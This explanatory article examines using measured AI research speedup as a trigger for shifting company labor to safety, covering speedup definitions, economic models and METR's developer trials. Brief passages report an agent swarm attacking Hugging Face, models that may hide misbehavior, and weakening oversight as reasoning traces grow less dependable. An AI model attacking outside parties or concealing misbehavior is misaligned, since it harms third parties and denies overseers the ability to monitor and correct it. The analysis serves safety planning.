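# Using measured AI research speedup to decide when to shift labor to safety

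## What the trigger is and why research speedup is proposed for it

A speedup trigger is a rule that shifts research labor toward safety once the measured speedup that AI gives to AI research passes a set level. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now use those models to help build the next ones, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how this changes their work. Under a trigger, once such a figure passed the set level, a company would move some of its researchers, computing power and AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer largely on their own) from making AI more capable to making it safer.

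### How a company's research works

Frontier companies do capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more through better training methods, better data or faster code. They also do safety research, which makes AI systems controllable, well-behaved and secure, or tests whether they are. A company's safety share is the fraction of its research labor, human and AI, that goes to safety, and outsiders cannot see it. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to estimate it by having a language model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, but warned that publications have only a dubious connection to the real split. A reader objected that the companies rarely publish the work that improves their frontier models, so the count misses much of the capabilities research.

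Both kinds of research also use the same computing power, and most of it goes to experimentation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic training data and other research.

Capabilities and safety research follow much the same steps. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four: researchers come up with ideas and choose among them, design an experiment, which means writing code and gathering data, run it while watching for failures, and analyze the results, which suggest the next idea. A capabilities researcher may suspect that a model would learn more if it saw its training data in a different order, while a safety researcher may suspect that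 a model behaves worse when it has no sign of being watched. Testing either idea requires writing code, running an experiment and interpreting the output. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories and adds two kinds of work that a short list easily leaves out: allocating people and computing power, and telling colleagues the results.

Agents now do much of the work in the middle of this sequence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The best Claude model averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The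 company cautions against reading this as a speedup of real training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as three days of research output for each human day. That overstates the result, because the figure counts the time agents spend running, and some of that time produces nothing useful.

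Humans still do most of the work at the two ends of the sequence, choosing what to try and judging the results. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic tested judgment more directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, gave models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the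 results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The feedback loop

A company trains a model and uses it for AI research, often before releasing it. Research goes faster, so the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, and that model speeds up research further. This process is called recursive self-improvement. The term covers anything from a model that tidies up data-filtering code to a model that designs its own successor without human help, which no system can yet do.

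How fast the loop turns depends on the steps that AI has not sped up. Computer engineers know the arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding and running experiments take 60% of a project's time and agents do them ten times faster, the whole project goes about 2.2 times faster. Even if that 60% took no time at all, the project would go only 2.5 times faster, because people would still spend as long as before on choosing, judging and checking. Anthropic has already seen human code review become a bottleneck as the volume of code grew.

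Pressure to speed up research can weaken oversight, because some of the slow steps in the loop are the ones in which people find out what the AI systems have done. A company in a race can relieve this bottleneck by reviewing less or by handing the review to AI. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can narrow this gap, since agents leave detailed logs and free up researchers' time. It can also widen the gap, because more code and more decisions arrive each week, and people who no longer do the work themselves lose their sense of where errors are likely to be.

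Safety research might also speed up, and the loop would be far less alarming if it kept pace with capabilities research. Chan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will. Agents do best where they can check their own success, and progress in safety is harder to measure than progress in capabilities, especially if models hide misbehavior. OpenAI concedes that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" (alignment is the work of making a model's aims match what people intend). Kahn quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that reading a model's written-out reasoning, one of the main ways to catch misbehavior, is becoming less dependable.

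Experts disagree on how far the loop will run. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where participants with strong views expected either rapid progress toward near-complete automation or an early plateau. Events since then have favored the first view, at least for the near term. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing role in building its successors.

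### The four parts of a trigger

Anyone who writes a speedup trigger has to decide what to measure, how to measure it, what threshold to set, and what action to take when it is reached. Marram, an invented company, has 100 researchers, 20 of them in safety. Its agents do 300 workdays of work each working day, split in the same proportion, so its safety share of labor is 20%.

| Part | What it settles | Marram's choice |
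|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Which speedup counts | Research speedup: how many times faster Marram finds better algorithms and training methods than it would without AI |
| Instrument | Who measures it, how, and how often | An estimate every two months from a staff survey and experiment records, with an outside auditor checking the work |
| Threshold | The reading that sets off the action | 2 or more, in two successive readings |
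| Action | What moves, how much and how soon | Safety share rises from 20% to 50% within 30 days, for staff, agents and experiment compute (the computing power for testing research ideas) |

Marram's estimate is 1.5 in January, 1.8 in March, 2.1 in May and 2.3 in July. The July reading is the second above 2, which meets the condition. Thirty researchers change teams by August, and 90 agent-workdays a day move with them. Requiring a second reading protects Marram against upending its plans over a fluke, but it also delays the shift by two months. The true value passed 2 between March and May, so by July the company had been working at about double speed for two to four months. Before anyone changed teams, it had made as much progress in that time as it would have made in four to eight months without AI.

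The choice of what to measure can matter more than the threshold. At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing around four times as much as they would have without AI. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR published findings in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. These figures measure different things, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A company with a threshold of 3 would have acted on either of the two larger figures but not on the smallest.

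Using speedup to decide when to reallocate labor is a proposal. The published company policies that mention speedup mostly require the company to tighten its security or write up the risks once speedup passes a certain point. Redirecting labor is nonetheless close to what the companies say they intend. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the stated safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI systems a growing role in safety work. A trigger would specify when to shift labor and how much.

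Companies have already changed course for other reasons. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models because a swarm of its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November 2026 to January and moved staff toward security and monitoring in the meantime. Amodei said the reason was a higher standard of safety. Anthropic also chose to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones, which moves no labor. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that such a wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

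### Why speedup, and not something easier to measure

Research speedup is awkward to measure, and a company could instead shift labor to safety when a model reaches a certain benchmark score or amount of computing power. The argument for using speedup is that it is the feared process itself, or at least its first step, while the other measures are proxies. Epoch AI makes this point about two popular proxies. Computing power is an input, and nobody knows how much of it is equivalent to a top researcher. The length of task a model can complete is measured on test suites that leave out much of what research involves, such as running five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear mark of success. A model might score very well on such a suite and change little at a company whose bottleneck lies elsewhere, or it might score modestly and change a great deal.

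Measured research speedup also gives some idea of how much AI labor a company could move to safety. Moving agents achieves little if they add little to research, but if they do three days of work for every day of human work, the company can expand its safety effort many times over without hiring anyone. OpenAI makes the same point, saying that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

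How well the labor would transfer to safety research is less certain. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 in computing costs. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The result is encouraging for safety problems that come with a score, but many do not, so a speedup measured on capabilities research probably overstates what the same agents could do for safety. Lifland, who is more skeptical, calls the companies' plans to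 speed up safety research with AI "nebulous" and doubts that a year or two would be enough to make superintelligent AI safe, even with such help.

A more practical advantage is that a company can track speedup between model releases. Companies usually run their major safety tests on a particular model at one point in time, but agent use changes from week to week as staff learn what to delegate. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher by agent use used coding agents only modestly; by mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day. Much of the relevant activity also involves models the company has not yet released, so it is recorded only in the company's own data.

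### Two reasons for doubt

The signal may come too late. Marram lost months to its own procedure even though its measurements were correct. Toner and colleagues raise a deeper problem: it may be hard to detect or rule out a runaway acceleration in advance. The rival camps at their workshop held different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data could fit either view. A speedup of 2 might be the start of a steep acceleration or the peak of a mild one. A threshold low enough to leave time to respond to a steep acceleration will sometimes pull researchers off capabilities work when the acceleration turns out to be mild. A company that accepts these delays to its capabilities work while its rivals do not has a motive to set the threshold higher.

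The company also has a motive to understate its speedup. When the figure is used only for publicity, a company may prefer a large one because it impresses investors and recruits. Once the same figure can lead to 30 researchers being moved off the next model, a small one becomes more convenient. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that "competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". A trigger relies on a company under that pressure to report the number that would set it back against its competitors.

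An outside assessor is useful only to the extent that the company lets it share what it finds. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

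## Choosing which speedup to measure

A company has to say which speedup it means before anyone can check it. People at AI companies and the forecasters who follow them use "productivity" and "uplift" for at least seven different quantities, and the largest can be five times the smallest at the same company in the same week.

### One researcher's week

Ruth, a researcher at Marram, used to spend half of her 40-hour week writing code and the other half choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. With agents she now produces code eight times as fast, but they don't help with the other half of her job. She still splits her time evenly, so each week she produces eight times as much code as before and the same amount of everything else. The table assumes that all of Marram's researchers work as she does.

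| Quantity | Definition | Ruth's week |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | How many times longer a given task would take without AI | 8 for coding, 1 for the rest |
| Share of work done by AI | The fraction of the work, by some count, that AI does | 89% |
| Value gain | How many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than without it | 2.8 |
| Labor speedup | How many times faster all staff would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it | 2.8 |
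| Parallel labor gain | How many times more staff, without AI, the company would need to be as productive as it is with AI | 8 |
| Research speedup | How many times faster the company finds better algorithms and training methods than it would without AI | 1.8 |
| Progress speedup | How many times faster overall AI capabilities improve than in a stated earlier period | 1.5 |

Task speedup is the easiest of these to understand, but it has two values for a whole week's work, depending on which week's tasks are measured. By hand, this week's work would take Ruth 160 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, 4.5 times as long as it took her. A week's work from before she had agents would now take 2.5 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, so she is only 1.8 times as fast on those tasks. The difference comes from task substitution, which means doing work that was not worth doing until AI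 made it quick. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, gives examples from his own workplace, such as building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If Ruth spends an hour on a tool that would have taken 20 hours by hand, it adds 20 hours to the by-hand total, even though she never thought it was worth that much time, or she would have built it years ago.

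Value gain corrects for this. In a May survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished it from speed and defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". If Ruth spends her time sensibly, her value gain is between 1.8 and 4.5, depending on how valuable extra code is to someone with no extra time to think about what to run.

Economists handle this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The best-known is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. For the powers, Kwa uses the share of time that researchers spent on each kind of work before AI. For Ruth this gives

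value gain = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

Each doubling of her code multiplies the value of her week by about 1.4, however much code she already writes.

A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, includes an elasticity, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa's examples are left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, and butter and margarine, where either will do. If code and the rest of Ruth's job are like shoes (an elasticity of 0), her value gain is 1.8, and the calculation matches Amdahl's law. At an elasticity of 1, the CES function becomes Cobb-Douglas. At 2, she would do best to spend nearly all her time coding, and her value gain would be 4.5. Ruth still splits her time equally between coding and the rest of her job, which points to an elasticity near 1. Kwa suggests that Anthropic could estimate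 the elasticity in the same way, by looking at how its researchers divide their time.

Labor speedup avoids the problem of which tasks to count. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defines it as how many times faster everyone would have to work, in meetings and reading as well as in coding, for the company to be just as well off without AI. (Mythos Preview is a Claude model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026.) He calls this "serial labor acceleration", and Kwa calls it "researcher uplift". If Ruth did everything 2.8 times as fast, she would produce 2.8 times as much of everything, which under Cobb-Douglas is worth the same as eight times the code alone. Her labor speedup therefore equals her value gain, but only because everyone in the example works alike. A colleague who used to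 code for four hours a week would gain a factor of only 1.2, and a company with many such people has a labor speedup well below what its heaviest coders experience. In April 2026 Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's labor speedup was about 1.55 overall and 1.75 for research engineering, with low confidence in both.

Doubling the staff speeds up research less than doubling everyone's speed, because people have to coordinate and some steps have to wait for others. If it took four times the staff to double the pace, Marram would need eight times its staff to match a labor speedup of 2.8. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a labor speedup of 10 to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much as it has by hiring, however many people it added. Because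 of this difference between staff and speed, the fact that Marram's agents do three workdays for each researcher's workday does not make its labor speedup 3 or 4.

The share of work done by AI is the least informative of these figures. Ruth's week of work would take 180 hours by hand, and coding would make up 160 of them, or 89%. Inferring that the company moves nine times as fast because humans now do only the remaining ninth would be wrong by a factor of three. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged code is also such a share, and Greenblatt sees no good way to turn one into a labor speedup.

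### From faster researchers to faster progress

A researcher who works four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers whom this research organization interviewed named the running time of experiments as the main limit on faster progress. One said that his field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Research speedup therefore depends on experiment compute as well as labor. Greenblatt combines the two in a Cobb-Douglas function:

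research speedup = (labor speedup)^0.55 × (compute growth)^0.45

Compute growth is the factor by which experiment compute has risen. The exponents add up to 1, so if staff work four times as fast and have four times the compute, research goes four times as fast. Doubling labor speed alone makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast. Holding compute growth at 1 isolates what AI contributes.

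Better algorithms are only part of what makes models more capable. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to them and about one third to larger training runs, which do not grow just because researchers work faster. So

progress speedup = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3.

A labor speedup of 4, the figure in Anthropic's staff poll, speeds up research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15, and progress by a factor of about 1.75. Greenblatt's own guess of 1.55 for the labor speedup gives a progress speedup of less than 1.2. Doubling the rate of progress requires a research speedup of 2.5, and therefore a labor speedup of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

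Greenblatt is unsure of the constants and considers labor exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the answer changes when one assumption varies and the others stay at his values.

| Assumption changed | Labor speedup that doubles progress |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 |
| Labor exponent 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Labor exponent 0.3 | 21 |
| All progress comes from algorithms | 3.5 |
| Half of progress comes from algorithms | 7.4 |
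| Elasticity between labor and compute 0.8 instead of 1 | 6.4 |
| Elasticity 0.67 | 9.1 |
| Elasticity 0.5 | No labor speedup is enough |

The last three rows replace Cobb-Douglas with the CES function, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to research compute and cognitive labor. In its general form,

research speedup = (γ*C*^*r* + (1 − γ)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), with *r* = (σ − 1)/σ,

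where *L* is the labor speedup, *C* is compute growth, γ is the weight on compute (here 0.45) and σ is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, labor and compute are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. With σ at 0.5 and compute held fixed, even infinitely fast researchers could speed up research only 2.2-fold and progress only 1.8-fold. The choice of elasticity can therefore matter more than the choice of exponent, and it matters most at large speedups. Greenblatt favors something close to Cobb-Douglas, but he trusts his formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

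The interviews with researchers favor a low elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. Company budgets are evidence against this. If labor and compute were strong complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their money on compute as chips got cheaper, which does not seem to have happened in the past few years. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, make a different argument by comparing imaginary companies that have the same total compute but differ in how many researchers they have and how long they work. Anyone who expects the company with fewer people and less time to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

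The damage slow researchers would do to a company is weaker evidence than it looks that fast ones would help it greatly. A CES function can imply both large losses from slower researchers and a ceiling on the gains from faster ones. With an elasticity of 0.5, slowing everyone down fourfold would cut research to 38% of its former pace, while speeding everyone up fourfold would raise it only 1.7-fold.

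Recent events at Anthropic are better evidence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the pace of progress there roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. He takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra labor barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. The doubling does not test the moderate view he finds more plausible, that compute caps progress at several times today's pace.

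### The dispute over what doubles progress

Greenblatt rounds his answer to a labor speedup of about 5. He reads the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, as requiring about 8. Greenblatt's formula is a simplified version of that model, and the gap between them is small, since lowering his labor exponent from 0.55 to 0.44 would close it.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats research labor as more than speed. It separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Automating coding gets experiments running sooner, but each further improvement helps less as the company runs short of experiment compute. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, which is a little like having more compute. Two companies with the same estimated labor speedup could therefore be in quite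 different positions, depending on whether their AI systems mostly write code or also have good research taste.

Anthropic's figure was far higher. The company estimated in its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, which also gave the fourfold poll result, that doubling progress would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the fourfold result was a labor speedup, the required labor speedup is about 40. By Greenblatt's formula, a labor speedup of 40 would make progress more than five times as fast. It would only double progress if the labor exponent were about 0.25, which is below the range he considers plausible.

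The statement is easier to defend if the poll result was not a labor speedup. If the true speedup was Greenblatt's 1.55, ten times that is about 15, which doubles progress if the labor exponent is 0.33, a low value but within his range. Greenblatt said the poll may have mostly captured "vibes" and Anthropic may have meant only that its progress might double once the poll reached 40. He asked the company to publish its reasoning or let a third party review it privately.

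By November there was evidence that doubling the pace of progress did not require an uplift of 40. METR had measured a rough doubling at Anthropic, and according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from internal models. That was three times the figure reported in the spring, whereas Anthropic had expected to need a tenfold rise. The comparison is loose, because the two staff figures may not measure the same thing and METR did not attribute all of the acceleration to AI. It also doesn't show which of the lower estimates is right, since staff could have reported 12 when the true uplift was 10 or when it was 5.

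Cotra's own estimate is about 10, and she gets there in three steps:

1. Doubling overall progress through better algorithms alone requires finding them perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this to 2 to 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
2. If labor and experiment compute matter about equally, the labor exponent is 0.5, and the labor speedup has to be the square of the research speedup. This gives a range of 4 to 9.
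3. Ideas get harder to find. A company that moves faster uses up the easy improvements faster, so after several months at the higher pace it needs a larger labor speedup to stay there.

Her first two steps closely match Greenblatt's analysis, and his figure of 5.3 falls near the middle of her range. They differ at the third step because his formula describes progress at a single moment and leaves out diminishing returns.

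An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that research at Marram gets twice as hard with each year's worth of progress at the old pace, while hiring and new compute double its research effort every year, so research moves at a steady pace. Then AI doubles the pace. With a labor exponent of 0.5, this takes a labor speedup of 4. Six months later, Marram has made a year's worth of progress and research is twice as hard, but ordinary growth has raised its effort only 1.4-fold. Keeping the doubled pace now takes a labor speedup of 8, and after a year it takes 16. If the labor speedup stayed at 4, research would slow back toward its old pace.

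The actual steepness of the climb depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which nobody knows well. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* lends some support to her point about growth, because it treats faster growth in the number and quality of researchers as one of two things that make progress faster after automation. Her point means that a trigger can't treat any fixed labor speedup as equivalent to doubled progress. A company that converted one into the other would need to redo the conversion six months later.

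### Matching the quantity to the decision

Research speedup is the best of these quantities for a trigger's threshold, because it is closest to the feedback loop the trigger guards against. It leaves out larger training runs, so a new data center cannot set off the trigger, and it gives little weight to code that nobody needed. But nobody observes research speedup directly, so a company has to estimate it from labor speedup or work backward from progress speedup. Both methods depend on the uncertain constants above.

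Measuring only AI's contribution can also hide a rapid change in the total pace of research. Kwa points out that compute is roughly tripling each year, which on Greenblatt's exponents raises the effective input to research about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. If experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while the labor speedup rose to 3.5, total research input would grow about fivefold, but AI would account for only a doubling. Some of that growth would be offset as new ideas became harder to find. A company that cares about how fast new capabilities arrive, whatever the cause, also needs to measure the total pace.

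Progress speedup bears most directly on how soon a dangerous capability will arrive, and outsiders can estimate it by testing models. Anthropic's policy uses it. As Cotra summarizes the policy, overall capabilities progress has to reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause has to be plausibly AI rather than compute or other inputs. The second condition is necessary because the measure compares two periods, and the company might have hired more people or been lucky between them. Progress speedup also lags, because a better training method affects it only after the company has trained a model with that method.

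Labor speedup responds earlier, because it changes as soon as staff use a new model well. It is also a good guide to how close a company is to fully automating research. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe that labor speedup was 4, he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI could take over all coding from four years to about 1.3 years. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought. Labor speedup also helps a company plan the shift to safety, because it gives a first estimate of what 30 researchers could do if they moved there with their agents, provided that the agents helped as much with safety work.

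The remaining quantities suit narrower decisions. Task speedup helps a team decide what to delegate, and value gain helps a manager judge whether the delegated work was worth having. A company choosing between hiring people and running more agents needs the parallel labor gain. The share of work done by AI helps in planning oversight, because it indicates how much output people did not write and may need to check.

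A company's rule has to name the speedup it uses, because the same number means different things on different scales. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, stress that AI making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger deal than AI making employees 1.7 times as productive. On Greenblatt's constants, a progress speedup of 1.7 requires a labor speedup of about 3.7. Marram's threshold is a research speedup of 2, which corresponds to a labor speedup of 3.5 and a progress speedup of 1.7. If its managers applied the 2 to labor speedup, they would move staff when research was only about 1.5 times as fast as without AI. If they applied it to progress speedup, they would wait for a labor speedup of 5.3. With labor speedup doubling every six months, the labor and progress readings would trigger the rule more than eight months apart.

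## Running randomized trials with and without AI

Most of these speedups are comparisons between work done with AI and the same work done without it, but at a company where everyone uses AI, nobody does the work without it any more. A randomized trial provides the comparison by having people do some tasks with AI and others without, chosen at random, so a large difference in time probably comes from the AI and not from easier tasks or better staff. Researchers call the difference "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as a change in human capability or performance attributable to AI access.

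### The steps of a trial

If Marram wanted to measure its task speedup this way, it would go through five steps.

1. Each participant lists real tasks for the coming weeks, such as fixing a bug in the code that loads training data, and describes each one closely enough to fix its scope.
2. The participant forecasts how long each task would take without AI.
3. A simulated coin flip assigns each task to "AI allowed" or "AI not allowed".
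4. The participant does all the tasks and records the time each one takes, including corrections after a colleague's review.
5. An analyst compares the times in the two groups.

Participants have to list their tasks before a coin flip decides whether they can use AI. Otherwise they could save easy tasks for the days without AI, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Listing tasks in advance also fixes the amount of work, so AI can't increase the measured speedup just by producing more code.

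The analyst could simply divide one average time by the other, but tasks vary from minutes to many hours, and a few long ones can dominate an average. METR's trials use a regression instead:

log(time) = *a* + *b* × AI + *c* × log(forecast) + error

Here AI is 1 if the participant was allowed to use AI tools and 0 if not. The forecast accounts for some tasks being bigger than others. *e*^*b* is the time with AI divided by the time without, so if *b* is −0.69, tasks take half as long with AI and the task speedup is 2.

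### METR's early-2025 trial

METR ran its first trial with AI tools from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and earned $150 an hour for taking part. When they could use AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

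| | Change in time with AI | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

AI made the developers slower, but afterward they believed it had made them faster. The 95% confidence interval for the change in completion time, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. A slight slowdown would fit the data, but a speedup of the size everyone expected would not. The developers judged the tasks themselves fairly well, since their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the times they recorded, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times.

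The regression estimate differed from the simple ratio of averages, which put the slowdown at 34% because the AI group had, by chance, received slightly harder tasks.

The result is more puzzling because the rules let participants work without AI whenever it didn't help. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence that five contributed. One was overconfidence, which would explain why people kept using a tool that slowed them down. The developers also knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they slowed down most on the kinds of task they had done before. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the models sometimes edited the wrong part. Participants accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and some spent an hour or more on attempts they then threw away. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking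 line had to stay because older data depended on it.

The evidence for each of these causes is only suggestive, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few in each. The evidence against some more mundane explanations is stronger. Developers broke the rule against using AI in only three of 54 recorded tasks. Those who worked in similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, and measuring time from screen recordings instead of the developers' own notes gave almost the same result. It remains possible that developers accepted slower work because it was easier, and 69% of them kept using Cursor after the trial.

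One participant, the only active maintainer of a million-line project, did 19 tasks on weekends over about a month, nine of them with AI. One of those nine, a performance problem the maintainer had expected to solve in 30 minutes, took more than four hours. The agents did not follow the project's conventions for writing tests, even with examples in neighboring folders, and one model kept adding a constant to a feature that is not in the relevant web standard. The maintainer found repetitive work more engaging with AI, like a game, but did not think it went faster. The maintainer expected running many agents in parallel to help more, but the trial was not set up to measure that.

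That way of working is now ordinary, and the models in the trial are several generations old, so the 19% slowdown is very weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The gap between what participants believed and what the trial measured will stay relevant longer, because it is the reason to run trials instead of much cheaper surveys.

### Why earlier trials found gains

Most trials before METR's found that AI helped. Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a basic web server and found that those with AI were 56% faster. Cui and colleagues followed 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that those with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. Almost all of these trials used weaker models than METR's trial did, so better AI cannot explain their better results. The differences must come from the tasks, the developers or how productivity was measured.

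A basic web server is a small new program, and any language model's training data contains many like it. A change to a ten-year-old codebase has larger consequences and lacks such close matches in the training data. The speedup also depends on the developer's experience. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that the 26% gain was concentrated among junior developers, that senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all, and that METR had recruited only such senior developers. Results also differ between companies, even with the same tool and measure. According to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot raised the weekly number of pull requests (code changes that a developer submits for review) by 13% to 22% at Microsoft and by 8% to 9% at Accenture.

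The measure used may also have overstated AI's effect, because a developer can split one piece of work into three pull requests or write longer code that does the same thing. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), a non-randomized study of 718 companies, Chen and Stratton found that adopting AI agents raised the amount of code by 20% to 30%, depending on how they counted it. They found no statistically significant rise in finished work and could rule out an increase of more than 12%. METR avoided this problem by measuring time on tasks that the developers had defined in advance.

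AI research at a frontier company resembles both settings. Its staff know their code as well as METR's maintainers knew theirs, but they also write many small, disposable scripts for single experiments, which is closer to writing a web server from scratch. Neither result therefore applies directly. The reanalysis *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* estimates that if the effect of AI varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeats of METR's trial could find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, even with no change in the models. A company that wants to act on its own speedup therefore has to run the trial on its own staff.

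### The late-2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with almost the same design as the first, and published the results six months later. It included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the data gave "an unreliable signal". For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), which is a task speedup of 1.22. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (−15% to +9%), a speedup of 1.04.

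The developers who had been slower with AI in early 2025 appeared to be faster with it by the end of the year, though both intervals include no effect. METR (2026) thought the true speedup was probably higher than these figures, because the trial was increasingly missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More and more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for pay. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had left some tasks off their lists because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One left out any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

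A few such omissions can hide most of a speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. The whole list takes 56 hours by hand and 18.4 hours with AI, a speedup of 3.0. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured speedup is 1.1. The regression weights every task equally regardless of length, so it would estimate a speedup of 1.7 on the full list and 1.1 without the two long tasks.

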